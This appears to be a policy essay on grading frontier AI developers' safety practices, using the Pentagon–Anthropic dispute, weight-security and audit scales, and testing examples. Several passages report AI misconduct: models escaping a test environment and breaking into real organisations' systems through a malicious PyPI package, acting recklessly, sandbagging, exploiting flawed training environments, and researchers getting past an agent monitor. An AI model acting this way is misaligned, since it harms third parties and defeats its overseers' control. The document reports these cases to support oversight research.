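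On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, which was still open in mid-November, according to Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. The result has been a partial ban. After the first rulings in spring, MeriTalk reported that Anthropic could not hold defence contracts and that defence contractors could not use Claude in their work for the Pentagon. The contractors could still use it for other work, and civilian agencies could keep working with the company. The September ruling appears not to have changed this.

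### How much did they need each other?

The department's behaviour suggests that it needed Claude more than it said. Hegseth told Anthropic that Claude had "exquisite capabilities", and after calling the company a security risk, he still wanted it to keep supplying Claude for up to six months. On 4 March, the day after Hegseth signed the designation, Michael emailed Amodei to say "we are very close here" on a new contract. In April, news outlets reported that the National Security Agency, which is part of the department, had begun deploying Anthropic's newer Mythos model.

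But the department had alternatives. Hegseth said that many other vendors had never raised Anthropic's concerns, and OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon within hours of the break. A buyer with four suppliers can do without one. If a safety requirement deterred all four, the department would have to back down or go without their models. This could happen because there are so few frontier developers.

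Even one developer's refusal could be a problem for a department with a firm requirement, if that developer has the best model at the time. The lead changes often, so this might happen several times a year, and each time some official would have a good argument for a waiver. Agencies made such exceptions under FedRAMP for cloud services that were probably easier to replace.

Anthropic could afford to say no, and it risked losing billions in revenue rather than drop its last two restrictions. Its revenue kept growing, though more slowly, and Mowshowitz attributes the slowdown mainly to stronger competition and customers' dissatisfaction with some of its models. Judge Lin's orders had blocked the widest measures for most of that time, so this growth does not show that Anthropic could easily have survived them. More than 100 business customers had contacted the company with concerns about the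 government's actions, and one partner switched to a competitor's model for a contract with the Food and Drug Administration.

Any developer can also stay out of a voluntary scheme, which is one reason researchers at RAND, an American policy research organisation, expect such schemes to have limited reach.

The dispute may also have made future compliance less attractive. Anthropic had passed the government's security checks and said it had received only positive feedback on Claude's performance, yet it lost its defence work within days. Trade associations for government contractors told the California court that their members feared similar treatment without any findings or process. A developer that doubts the government will honour a good rating should reduce G. In the worked example, if the developer gives the contract a 50% chance of surviving the next political quarrel, G falls from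 $40 million to $20 million, which is less than the cost of compliance even without any delay.

### Does the buyer want more safety?

The government's leverage depends on which kind of safety is at issue. The department wanted control over how it used Anthropic's product. It was not asking Anthropic to weaken the protection of its model weights or stop testing for dangerous capabilities. A buyer can object to a supplier's restrictions on use and still want the model protected from spies. The fear of tampering that Michael expressed is also a reason to examine how a developer trains and checks its models. A grade for security, careful testing or incident reporting would fit these interests.

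A grade that rewarded developers for limiting what their customers can do would conflict with the "any lawful use" clause in the department's contracts. Many safety frameworks include such limits, since a developer may decide that a model is safe for some uses and too unreliable for others. A developer that applied this judgement to the military would lose the work, however good its other practices were. Unless the department changed the clause, its contracts would tend to go to the developers most willing to give up such limits.

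*Anthropic IPO filing warns of 'political backlash' over AI safety* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the company warned investors of extra scrutiny and "disproportionate regulatory action" because of its reputation for caution. Companies tend to list every risk they can think of in these filings, but this one had already led to a lawsuit and a lost contract. A competitor might conclude that it is safer to say less about the dangers of its models, even if it still tests for them.

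The case is only indirect evidence of what would happen if the government asked for stricter practices. Anthropic said that dropping its limits would contradict its founding purpose, so it had a reason to refuse that was unrelated to profit. It would presumably have welcomed many stricter requirements. A developer that cares less about safety might readily accept looser terms but resist expensive tests. The early negotiations are better evidence of the effect of ordinary commercial pressure. Before anyone made threats, the department had persuaded Anthropic to give up most of its restrictions for a sum that was very small relative to the company's finances.

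The law probably allows a safety requirement. Judge Lin said that the department was free to choose its AI supplier, and the appeals court accepted that it could exclude one over a term it considered essential. Anthropic's own lawyer argued that a government dissatisfied with a model could decline to buy it, according to Bloomberg's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026). With an eligibility requirement, the government would decline to buy from developers with poor practices. On its own, such a requirement would put less than 1% of Anthropic's revenue at stake. The measures that threatened billions went much further than declining to buy, and Judge Lin found them illegal.

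## What would a graded assessment of an AI developer measure?

A buyer that wanted to grade AI developers would first need a scale. Several organisations have published AI maturity models, including the institute that wrote the original CMM, but these mostly measure how well an organisation uses AI. A company can use AI very well without knowing how to build a powerful model safely.

### Models for organisations that adopt AI

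In June 2026 the Software Engineering Institute and the consulting firm Accenture released an AI Adoption Maturity Model. Its five levels are exploratory, implemented, aligned, scaled and future-ready. According to Carnegie Mellon University's *CMU's Software Engineering Institute and Accenture Release New Framework*, the framework's developers surveyed nearly 600 practitioners, reviewed more than 100 earlier efforts and ran pilots at several Fortune 500 companies.

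The maturity model is meant to help companies get more value from AI, since 95% of them reportedly see little or no return on it. Risk and governance make up one of its eight areas, so an assessment would cover some safeguards. But an insurer that buys all its AI from other companies could reach the top level. A frontier developer might score well mainly because its staff use AI in everything they do, even if it barely tests its own models for danger.

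Two other models are for government agencies. The research organisation CNA published its *AI Maturity Model for Government Agencies* in 2025. It has 450 milestones, and an agency compares its activities with them, rates itself and chooses a goal. In the sample output, an agency rates its procurement process as "Performed" and aims for "Established". The General Services Administration has a similar planning tool, but *AI Capability Maturity* describes the tool as "not meant to normatively assess capabilities". Neither model would tell an agency much about a developer, but both could help it examine itself. Lloyd Mosemann complained in 2002 that many defence programme offices did not understand software well enough to buy it. An office that can't interpret a safety test has the same problem.

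ISACA's new CMMI AI Maturity model sounds closer to what a buyer of frontier models needs, but a pilot at GTSC, a government contractor, shows little about how it would apply to a company that trains such models. In ISACA's account, GTSC found that its staff were adopting AI faster than managers could control it. The company then appointed a chief AI officer, wrote an AI security policy, began training staff and took central control of which AI tools they could use. These steps are sensible for a company worried about leaking clients' data to an outside chatbot. They do not include protecting model weights or testing for dangerous capabilities, which GTSC had no reason to do because it does not train frontier models.

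### Security levels for model weights

The best-developed scale for frontier developers measures how well they protect model weights from theft. RAND's *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024) defines five security levels according to which attackers a company could probably stop.

| Level | Attackers it should stop | Some of the measures |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | Basic security |
| SL2 | Outsiders using common methods | Industry best practice throughout; all copies of the weights on a few monitored systems |
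| SL3 | Criminal gangs and the company's own staff | Few people with access; software that makes the weights hard to copy; two independent layers of security |
| SL4 | Most routine operations by leading state hackers | Hardware limits on how fast data can leave; four independent layers |
| SL5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states | Weights on a completely isolated network, except those in commercial use; eight independent layers |

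Each level includes the requirements of the levels below it. The 110 NIST requirements that CMMC applies to contractors, or an equivalent, are only one item in SL3, and compliance with FedRAMP High is only one item in SL4. A developer that satisfied both government schemes would still have a lot to do to reach SL4.

RAND interviewed 32 experts, 14 of them at frontier AI companies, about what each level would take. They largely agreed about SL1 and SL2 but disagreed widely about the highest levels. Some thought the SL3 measures would be enough against any attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder a leading state that had made stealing the weights a priority. They also disagreed about whether weights can be secure if more than a few dozen people can access them. An SL2 grade would therefore have much more expert agreement behind it than an SL4 grade.

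A good assessment would include a skilled team that tries to steal the weights, as RAND's list requires from SL3 upwards. Checking off the measures would not be enough. RAND points out that a thief needs only one route, so a forgotten copy of the weights on a poorly protected server can make all the other precautions useless.

RAND did not set up a body to certify companies, and there are few public results. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (July 2025) stated that no company met SL3. If that was right, a criminal gang or a disgruntled employee had a realistic chance of stealing a frontier model.

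*SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) is a first draft of detailed requirements for the top level, published in March with contributions from security staff at frontier developers. It assumes an attacker with about 1,000 experts, several years and up to $1 billion. Developers would have to keep weights in sealed-off parts of an isolated network and physically limit how fast data could leave. At 100 kilobytes a second, copying out two terabytes of weights would take about 230 days.

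The same limit obstructs legitimate work and, according to the draft, may make training across several sites infeasible. The project therefore aims to give developers the option of SL5 by 2028 or 2029, rather than move them to it now. Buildings and specialised chips take years to prepare, so a buyer would have to ask for SL5 years before needing it.

A high grade for protecting model weights also doesn't cover the company's research secrets. Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026), in *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, proposed a separate five-level scale for these secrets and identified 44 ways to steal them. An employee can give away a valuable training technique in a short conversation, which limits on data transfer would not prevent.

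### How sure is the auditor?

Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, founded an institute called AVERI to promote outside audits of frontier developers. AVERI mainly does research and does not aim to become the industry's auditor (Brundage, *The Launch of AVERI*). *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, January 2026) proposed four AI assurance levels, or AALs. An AAL grades how far a reader can rely on the audit, so an auditor could conclude with very high assurance that a company's safeguards are terrible.

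| Level | Typical length | Auditor's access | What the audit can miss | Rough cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Weeks to a few months | Several versions of a model, through an external interface, and a few internal documents | Capabilities that take skill to bring out; gaps between documents and practice | $300,000–$600,000 |
| AAL-2 | Months at least | Deeper access to models, internal records and staff | Problems outside the sample; secret training runs | $1 million or more |
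| AAL-3 | Several years | All models, relevant decisions and staff, with continuous monitoring | Extremely sophisticated deception | Several million dollars a year |
| AAL-4 | Continuous | Also hardware checks and surprise inspections | Entirely new methods of evasion | Several million dollars a year |

The costs are rough estimates. Auditors have already carried out some assessments at AAL-1. Brundage and colleagues thought that AAL-2 would be possible by mid-2026 and that the two highest levels might be ready during 2027 if investment began soon. They recommend AAL-1 as a minimum for frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies.

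A buyer could combine this scale with a maturity level. Suppose two developers both hold Level 3, but one auditor spent three weeks with documents the company had chosen and the other spent six months checking them against internal records. The second rating deserves more trust, but a buyer who saw only "Level 3" couldn't tell the two apart.

Higher levels would also require more independent auditors. At AAL-1 an auditor only has to disclose conflicts of interest, while at AAL-3 the money must come from someone other than the audited company. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026), AI safety claims still rest entirely on companies' own tests or on assessors the companies choose.

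### Grading what developers publish

Other groups grade developers from outside, without needing their permission. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025), from the nonprofit SaferAI, scored the safety frameworks of 12 companies against 65 criteria. Each framework received a score from 0% to 100% on each criterion, and firm promises scored higher than phrases such as "we may consider".

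Anthropic scored highest with 34%, followed by OpenAI with 33%. The median was 18%, and Cohere scored lowest with 8%. Low scores are not surprising, because the criteria come from industries such as aviation and nuclear power, which have had decades to develop their methods. But any of the companies could have scored 54% by copying the best feature of every rival's framework.

SaferAI published its reasons for all 780 scores, so a company or a rival can dispute any of them. It also disclosed that it had helped write the framework of G42, an Emirati company that came third.

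The overall score is an average, so a company can offset a serious gap with higher scores elsewhere. xAI scored 5% for its plans to reduce risks but 22% for identifying them, and received 16% overall. The CMM's scoring rule would have limited its rating to the level of its weakest area.

SaferAI also graded only written commitments, which is a more basic limitation. A company could promise an outside audit, hire an incompetent auditor and still earn the marks for it. Stelling and colleagues note that xAI released Grok 4 without a model card, although it had promised in its framework to share test results. A careful company that publishes little would score too low. Written policies also change, and in February 2026 Anthropic replaced the one that had earned the top score.

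Stelling and colleagues mention two other rubrics for these frameworks, one by Alaga and colleagues with seven criteria, graded A to F, and one by Titus with nine criteria. Neither paper applied its rubric to any company.

The best-known rating covers more than written policies. For the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), a panel of experts graded nine companies on 37 indicators, including their risk assessments, current harms and openness. eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026) gives the leading scores from the July edition, on a scale where an A is worth 4.0:

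| Company | Score | Grade |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.66 | C+ |
| OpenAI | 2.28 | C |
| Google DeepMind | 2.01 | C |

xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed. No company earned more than a D+ for existential safety, which concerns its preparations for controlling much more capable AI. The reviewers also found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or dropped commitments to pause development, according to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026).

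A C+ starts at 2.3, so OpenAI missed it by 0.02. That gap hardly matters to a newspaper reader, but a buyer that required a C+ would have rejected OpenAI because of it, even though another panel could easily have reversed the result.

The Pentagon would have another reason not to adopt this index. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) reports that its reviewers flagged the industry's move into military work as an emerging risk of harm. If the Pentagon asked developers for a grade on this index, they might therefore lose marks for selling to it.

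ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for managing AI, is pass or fail, with no levels. An outside certification body examines a company's policies and records to decide whether it passes. Anthropic announced in January 2025 that it had passed. *Safety Frameworks and Standards* (Ziosi, Gealy et al., 2025) explains that this kind of standard governs how an organisation runs its processes to meet its objectives, and that managing risk is only one part of it. A certificate is therefore decent evidence that someone is responsible for AI risks and keeps records, but weak evidence that the company would find a dangerous capability.

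### Capability thresholds

Developers' own safety frameworks also contain levels, but these grade how dangerous a model is. Under a typical rule, the company must add certain safeguards before releasing a model that can substantially help someone build a biological weapon.

The developer writes the thresholds and usually decides whether a model has reached them. Pistillo (2025), in *Towards Frontier Safety Policies 'Plus'*, summarises complaints that many thresholds are too vague to check. For instance, reasonable people could disagree about whether a model provides "meaningfully improved assistance" with a weapon. Ziosi and colleagues add that frameworks often don't explain why a threshold is set where it is, or how likely and severe the harm would be beyond it.

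Thresholds can be combined with the other scales. Google DeepMind's framework uses RAND's levels to state how well the company should protect a model that reaches a given threshold. A maturity assessment could then examine whether the company would notice that a model had reached the threshold, and whether it would provide the promised protection. Without that check, it would be hard to tell whether a developer whose models never reach a threshold has harmless models or poor tests.

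### A Level 4 developer that misses the danger

The example of testing a model for dangerous capabilities before release shows what a maturity level would add. The criteria below are illustrative and follow the logic of the CMM.

| Level | What the developer does |
|---|---|
| 1 | No requirements. Staff test a model if they think of it and have time. |
| 2 | Every release has a written test plan, a record of which version staff tested, and a named person who must see the results before approving it. |
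| 3 | All teams follow one company procedure. It lists the dangers to test for and the results that trigger stronger safeguards. Someone outside the team reviews each plan. |
| 4 | The company measures its own testing. It repeats tests, calculates margins of error, checks that graders agree and investigates unusual results. |
| 5 | The company traces every danger it missed to a cause, changes the procedure and checks that the change worked. |

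Suppose a Level 4 developer wants to know whether its new model can break into a corporate computer network on its own. Staff build 40 simulated networks and have the model attack each one five times. It succeeds in 10 of the 200 attempts, or 5%, with a margin of error of about three percentage points. That is below the company's 20% threshold for stronger safeguards. The graders agree on nearly every attempt, and the result fits the trend from earlier models, so the company releases the model.

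An assessor would find everything that Level 4 requires. But a real attacker does not have to stop after one attempt. If each attempt had an independent 5% chance of success, the chance of getting in at least once in 50 tries would be

1 − 0.95⁵⁰ ≈ 0.92

An attacker could run 50 attempts cheaply and would know immediately when one worked. Some defenders would notice the failures and respond, but many would not.

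The 5% average doesn't show whether repeated attempts would help. Extra attempts might achieve nothing on the other 38 networks if all 10 successes came from two badly protected ones, where the model got in every time, but they could be very dangerous if the successes came from 10 different networks. The company's records showed which networks the successes came from, but its procedure required only the average.

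The test had other faults. Staff tested the version of the model they planned to release, which they had trained to refuse harmful requests, so some of its failures were refusals that a determined user could get around. They also gave it only basic tools and half an hour per attempt. The margin of error doesn't account for any of these problems, because it covers only how much the result would vary if staff repeated the same test.

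Meeting Level 5 would not have led the company to catch the mistake in time, because Level 5 requires a company to learn from dangers it has missed, and here the first sign of the danger might be a real attack.

Several kinds of additional evidence would have exposed the danger before release. The simplest is separate results for each network, with 50 attempts allowed at each. Another is results from a version of the model without the trained refusals. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to have such a version so they can judge the worst case. An independent team could also build better tools and choose its own targets.

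Not every outside audit would be enough. Brundage and colleagues warn that an AAL-1 audit misses capabilities that only sophisticated methods bring out. An AAL-2 auditor might repeat some of the company's tests, but repeating this one properly would give about 5% again. It would be more useful for the auditor to make its own attempts to get the model to misbehave and to check for sandbagging, in which a model deliberately does worse on a test than it could.

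The company's own staff may also have known. If its security team was already using the model to break into practice networks, an assessor with access to internal messages could find that out in an afternoon. GovAI's *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, from September 2026, reports that chief executives of frontier companies recently committed to hosting evaluators with access similar to an employee's. It recommends that these evaluators be present continuously and publish detailed reports at least every three months.

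The buyer could write a stricter criterion for Level 3, such as "tests show what a well-equipped attacker could achieve". This would address the real problem, but an assessor would need to know a lot about hacking to apply it, and experts might disagree about how well equipped the attacker should be.

### Which practices reduce harm?

Even a developer with excellent tests might not be much safer, because nobody has shown which AI safety practices reduce serious harm. Stelling and colleagues acknowledge this when they write that better frameworks could improve safety "assuming Framework quality correlates with risk reduction". RAND also drew on expert judgement for its lists, though evidence from real attacks informed them. Ziosi and colleagues point out that general risk-management standards have been used for decades in fields such as aviation and medical devices. That is a good reason to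 try similar methods, but they add that the standards were not written with frontier AI in mind.

Researchers studying the CMM could count thousands of software defects, but catastrophes are much rarer. Suppose five developers adopt a practice that halves each one's yearly risk of causing a catastrophe from 2% to 1%, and five others stay at 2%. Together the ten would cause an average of 0.15 catastrophes a year. By a standard statistical calculation, researchers would need to observe nearly 70 catastrophes to have a good chance of detecting the difference, and at that rate this would take more than 400 years.

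The practices would change long before then. Krywko reported in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* (September 2026) that AI systems are evolving faster than the methods for evaluating them. A practice that works on this year's models may therefore be useless on next year's.

Maturity models have a poor record on validation even where the evidence is easier to collect. *A measurement framework to assess software maturity models* (Alshareef, 2025) cites a review by dos Santos-Neto and Costa of 409 articles on maturity models from 1973 to 2017. Only 12 (3%) reported validation. The other models may still have been useful, and the review did not concern AI safety. But validation in this field can mean interviews or a survey of users, which is much easier than showing that a higher level leads to better results. Anyone who proposes a new five-level scale for AI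 developers should expect buyers to ask for stronger evidence than interviews or surveys.

Researchers could start by measuring events that happen more often than catastrophes. They could hire teams to try to steal model weights, count the capabilities that a developer's tests missed and outsiders later found, or plant a warning sign and time the company's response. Ten developers could produce dozens of such results a year, enough to learn whether companies with higher grades do better. Inferring from these results whether a company would prevent a catastrophe would still require judgement, but only a little in the case of theft, because if hired attackers can take a company's weights every year, a foreign intelligence agency probably can too.

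## Which lessons of the CMM carry over to frontier AI?

The Pentagon designed its scheme for thousands of contractors that wrote software by familiar methods and made mistakes often enough that they could be counted. Only a handful of companies train frontier models, and their methods change within months. The harms that matter most are rare, and few outsiders can judge the work. These differences make a graded scheme harder to run in some ways and easier in others.

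### Few developers and few assessors

A buyer could examine every frontier developer in depth, which was never possible with defence contractors. In autumn 2026 METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, spent about eleven weeks assessing Anthropic. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) puts the staffing at the equivalent of two and a half full-time people. That is about 28 person-weeks of work. If each of ten developers needed five investigations of that size every year, on subjects such as security and dangerous-capability tests, the whole programme would take about 30 full-time people. CMMC had about 100 assessment firms but could not have reached its 80,000 contractors in time.

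The small number of frontier developers also makes it harder to keep results anonymous and assessors independent. The Software Engineering Institute could publish averages for hundreds of companies without exposing any of them, but an average of four developers reveals a lot about each. A CMM assessor who offended one contractor could work for another. METR has only a few developers it could work with, and it acknowledges that it could lose access later if it criticises a developer's redactions.

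Finding 30 suitable people would probably be harder than paying them, since METR alone raised commitments of about $71 million in the six months to August 2026. The Software Engineering Institute could train a government evaluator in four days because its trainees already knew software and only had to learn a method. An assessor of a frontier developer has to know how a test can understate a model's abilities and how a model might deceive its testers. Most people with that knowledge presumably work for developers or might like to, which can create conflicts of interest. One member of METR's team had received and declined a job offer from Anthropic, so a colleague without that conflict reviewed the person's work.

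Assessors are scarce, and they also tend to go where developers invite them. METR's list of updates from March to early November 2026 includes eight reviews and tests of individual developers, six of Anthropic and two of OpenAI. The supply of assessors is growing, though. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) names SecureBio and Accenture as further evaluators and mentions early talks with others.

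CMMC's rule that a government team must first examine an assessment firm's own security carries over directly, because an organisation that holds several developers' secrets is an obvious target. METR (2026) reported that attackers stole one of its access keys for public models in March and probed its systems in May, though it believes they reached nothing sensitive.

### Practices that change within months

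A CMMI rating lasts three years. In 2026, Anthropic overhauled its training environments in April, paused its cybersecurity tests in July, wrote new rules for its testing partners in August and gave outside evaluators employee-like access in October. By the end of the year, the company differed noticeably from the one a March rating would have described, even leaving aside its new models. An old CMM rating could also mislead a defence buyer, but it took longer to become outdated.

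Detailed technical requirements age just as fast. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reports that in August 2026 OpenAI was rewriting its safety framework, most of which dated from 2023, when many of the dangers it covered were still theoretical.

Ordinary engineering discipline goes out of date much more slowly. In reinforcement learning, a developer trains a model by rewarding it for success at tasks in practice environments. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes how its staff were, by spring, building these environments faster than they could vet them, and some environments rewarded cheating. Some training runs had also accidentally used the model's written reasoning, which could teach a model to hide its real reasoning. Anthropic froze all changes for about a month, wrote a common specification and required every repaired environment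 to pass a new review. The review flagged more than 10% of the environments in use.

A CMM assessor from 1993 would have recognised both the problem and the fix, since change control belongs to Level 2 and a shared standard to Level 3. The higher levels would also have been useful. Anthropic later found that human reviewers had dismissed some valid warnings as false alarms, which kept flawed environments in training for longer. A record that each warning had been reviewed would not have revealed these errors. The company had to check how often the dismissed warnings were right, which is the kind of measurement Level 4 requires.

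### The test environment that was online

Anthropic regularly tests its models with capture-the-flag exercises, in which the model has to break into a machine and find a hidden piece of information. An outside firm, Irregular, built some of these exercises. The instructions told Claude that it was in a simulation with no internet access, but because of a misunderstanding between the two companies, some of the machines were online.

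Claude models broke into real organisations' systems during seven test runs between January and July 2026. In the worst case, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package on PyPI, the main public library of Python software. Fifteen real systems installed it within about an hour, and the model used credentials from one of them to get into a security company's database.

Nobody at Anthropic, Irregular or the victims Anthropic managed to reach had noticed the four incidents. On 21 July, OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped from a test and reached the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Anthropic began searching its records two days later and found three of its four incidents by the next day, according to its *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026).

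An assessor could have asked for many different practices, and most would not have helped:

| Requirement | Likely effect |
|---|---|
| A written test plan that says the environment is offline | Records the mistake, because everyone believed it |
| A contract that says who must check the network | May expose the misunderstanding |
| An attempt to reach the internet from every machine before each run | Catches the fault |
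| Live monitoring that can stop a run | Stops the attack, though the network is still open |
| A review of some transcripts afterwards | Probably misses the attack |
| An incident log | Records the attack once someone has found it |

If the third requirement said only that staff must confirm that the test is offline, they could check the machine where the model starts and miss the other machines it can reach from there.

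The review of transcripts shows why rare harms need different checks from common defects. Anthropic's first search covered 141,006 runs, six of which involved a break-in. An assessor who read 1,000 of them at random would have had about a 4% chance of seeing at least one of the six. A 95% chance would have required reading more than 55,000. A CMM assessor could learn a lot from a few projects because missed reviews and poor estimates are common. For rare events, it is better to look for the conditions that allow them, such as a network connection that should not exist, which is easy to find.

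Anthropic could also have had a good rating while all this was happening, because in April it began a company-wide effort to improve its security. It moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work. Each team had to meet strict criteria before returning to its old job, and most had done so by early summer. But the company says the effort overlooked its evaluations, especially those that other firms ran. Under the CMMI, this gap would probably have fallen under supplier agreement management, the one area that assessors could set aside as not applicable.

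Preparing for an outside assessor helped. In August, while assembling records for METR, Anthropic found transcripts that the first search had missed, and they contained the fourth incident, from January. This is a small example of what Humphrey and colleagues had hoped for in 1987, that contractors would improve as they prepared for an evaluation.

A better network check would have prevented the break-ins, but Anthropic would not have learned from it how its models behave when they encounter a real target. In July the company described the incidents as closer to an operational failure than a fault in the models. By September it had concluded that the models had also been reckless and had interpreted evidence in whatever way let them continue. Anthropic had not found this in its checks before release, partly because it had never tried an exercise that mixed signs of simulation and reality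 and had no permitted solution.

It has since added such a test. In a simulated version, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, and two newer models did so about 30% of the time. Models can behave differently when they detect signs of a test, so even a sound process may produce misleading evidence.

### What could an assessor verify at OpenAI?

OpenAI has made several changes that sound easier to check. In August 2026 it paused some reinforcement learning for two weeks. From 20 September to 1 October it paused the training and evaluation of its most capable models, after a research model gained limited internet access. Its November account, *Managing frontier AI risk*, describes its current rules. Frontier training has no live internet access, and OpenAI's strongest models continually test the containment. A central system can stop a job's model output within 35 seconds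 of an order to halt. Staff must review a model before it moves from research to internal use, and again before release.

An assessor could confirm the dates of a pause from the records of OpenAI's computing clusters. Judging what the pause covered would be harder, because OpenAI decided which models counted as its most capable and could have used the spare computers for other work. The assessor would need a list of every large training job, including those that OpenAI had left out of the pause.

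The containment and the halt system are the easiest to verify, because an assessor can test them without relying on documents. The assessor could secretly open a connection in a harmless test job and see whether anyone finds it, or order a halt without warning and time the response. If 20 surprise halts all worked, the true failure rate could still be as high as 14%, at 95% confidence. Lowering that limit to 1% would take about 300 halts without a failure.

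But the 35 seconds begin only when someone gives the order. According to SmarterX, OpenAI's goal in August was to raise an alert within 30 minutes of worrying behaviour. Someone then has to read the alert and decide what to do. A model could do a lot of damage in that time, so an assessor should measure the whole interval, starting from the behaviour itself.

Outsiders can also test the monitoring behind those alerts. A METR employee and a colleague from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent three weeks trying to get past OpenAI's system for monitoring its internal AI agents and found several new weaknesses. OpenAI says it has fixed those that affected its working systems, but METR had not verified this when it published the results in October. Testers could check the fixes on a second visit.

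The staged reviews are more like the CMM's management practices and have the same weakness. An assessor can easily establish that a review took place and who approved the model, but it takes more work to learn whether the reviewers saw the worst results and whether they have ever refused approval. OpenAI says that its stricter requirements are slowing releases, and an assessor could check this by comparing planned release dates with actual ones.

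The rules also have to cover the right models. The risk process in OpenAI's frontier governance framework applies to released models and only in some cases to models used internally. The model that prompted the September pause was still in research. The newer reviews begin at that stage, so an assessor should check that the reviewers' list includes every research model.

OpenAI now also writes safety cases. Judging one takes expertise. The best example is from May, when METR (2026) reviewed part of an Anthropic risk report and decided that it did not adequately support its conclusion. Among other problems, Anthropic had relied on a staff survey that was too small and too loosely worded to provide much evidence about the overall risk. A checklist would have missed this problem, because it would have recorded only that Anthropic had done a survey.

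### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

In its autumn assessment, METR examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. This matters for safety because models that help build their successors could leave less time to find and fix problems. Anthropic provided test scores for unreleased models, figures on training and computing power, internal forecasts, and about 15 interviews with staff. METR chose its own methods and reached its own conclusions, but Anthropic could refuse individual requests. Brinsa (2026) points out in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that METR did not ask to try the unreleased models itself.

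Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. They would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times as fast. The main benchmark gave 1.9, but other reasonable analyses of it gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. METR roughly guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the current acceleration.

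The public cannot check much of this. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR's team had found most informative, to remove confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers". METR was allowed to say where the redactions mattered, and it listed the kinds of evidence it could not discuss. This is considerably more open than the Software Engineering Institute's practice of keeping individual results entirely confidential, but readers still have to trust METR's judgement.

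A purchaser could still learn something about how far to trust the developer's statements. In August, Anthropic had told the public that AI was speeding up its research, but by less than a factor of two. The company was less certain in a private version that METR read, according to Brinsa, and METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of its main indicators. By that figure the public statement was accurate, but METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative.

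The difference mattered because the company's safety policy has a threshold for this kind of acceleration. METR's evaluators agreed in *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that the risk of catastrophe from Anthropic's mid-July models was low, but thought the company might already have crossed its early warning threshold. Ajeya Cotra, another METR researcher, went further and wrote in a post that it appeared to have done so (quoted in Mowshowitz, *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, 2026). On 10 November Anthropic said in a securities filing that, based on what it expected from future models, it had met its threshold for AI-accelerated progress.

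The result also affects how often a buyer should repeat an assessment. If models are improving at twice the old rate, then over the three years a rating is valid, they will make as much progress as they previously made in six. Using METR's lower and upper figures, the equivalent would be about four or nine years.

The assessment gives very little information about the practices a purchaser would want to grade. It does not cover how well Anthropic protects its model weights or tests for dangerous capabilities. METR had planned to check how the company divides its computing power between safety and capabilities, but Anthropic dropped that part midway, before METR reached a conclusion.

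A government buyer might be able to see more than the public. Anthropic justified the redactions by saying that rivals could use the information, and a defence department does not train competing models. Other subjects may also be less secret. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* examined the risk that AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI would act against their developers' wishes. The companies let METR use their most capable internal models and read the models' raw reasoning. Apart from exceptions noted in the text, they withheld nothing important to the conclusions. A report on safeguards may therefore be easier to publish than one on the speed of research.

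Some critics doubt that METR can hold a developer to account. Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR is too small and too close to Anthropic. Some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and it shares a building with some of them. An accountant with comparable ties might have to withdraw from an audit. However, METR took no payment from Anthropic apart from free use of its models, and it published criticisms of the company. It is more independent than a CMM lead assessor employed by the supplier.

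Gyges is more convincing about the evaluators' authority. Anthropic's chief executive had compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors regulators place inside banks, but Anthropic can end METR's access whenever it likes, while a bank cannot send its supervisors away. A purchaser could at least make continued access a condition of the contract.

### Laggards and leaders

Standards usually describe what the best companies already do, so they can improve the practices of weaker companies but seldom change those of the leaders. The Orange Book, for example, led many vendors to make modest changes but few to go much further. In AI, the company with the most capable model also tends to meet new dangers first. Nobody knows how to predict reliably whether a model will be reckless outside a test, so no standard could have given Anthropic a method for doing so.

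On this view, a graded requirement would have the most effect on developers that have published little and invited little outside scrutiny, which are also the ones buyers know least about.

But leading developers also neglect well-known practices. Anthropic admitted in August that its tests had largely relied on a single layer of defence when they needed several. Checking that a sealed network is really sealed was already a familiar idea. In *When AI doesn't know the target is real*, written for the security company Sophos, McKerchar argued that security fundamentals known for three decades still decide how such incidents turn out. Safety frameworks have similar gaps. Even the top scorer in SaferAI's ratings could have done much better by copying its rivals.

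Competition may be part of the reason. The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring* reports that just before OpenAI announced its August pause, Anthropic had argued that its own safeguards made one unnecessary. Both companies were preparing to sell shares to the public, and neither was willing to stop. OpenAI's monitoring uses about a fifth as much computing power as the models it monitors, and a rival could use that computing power to serve customers instead.

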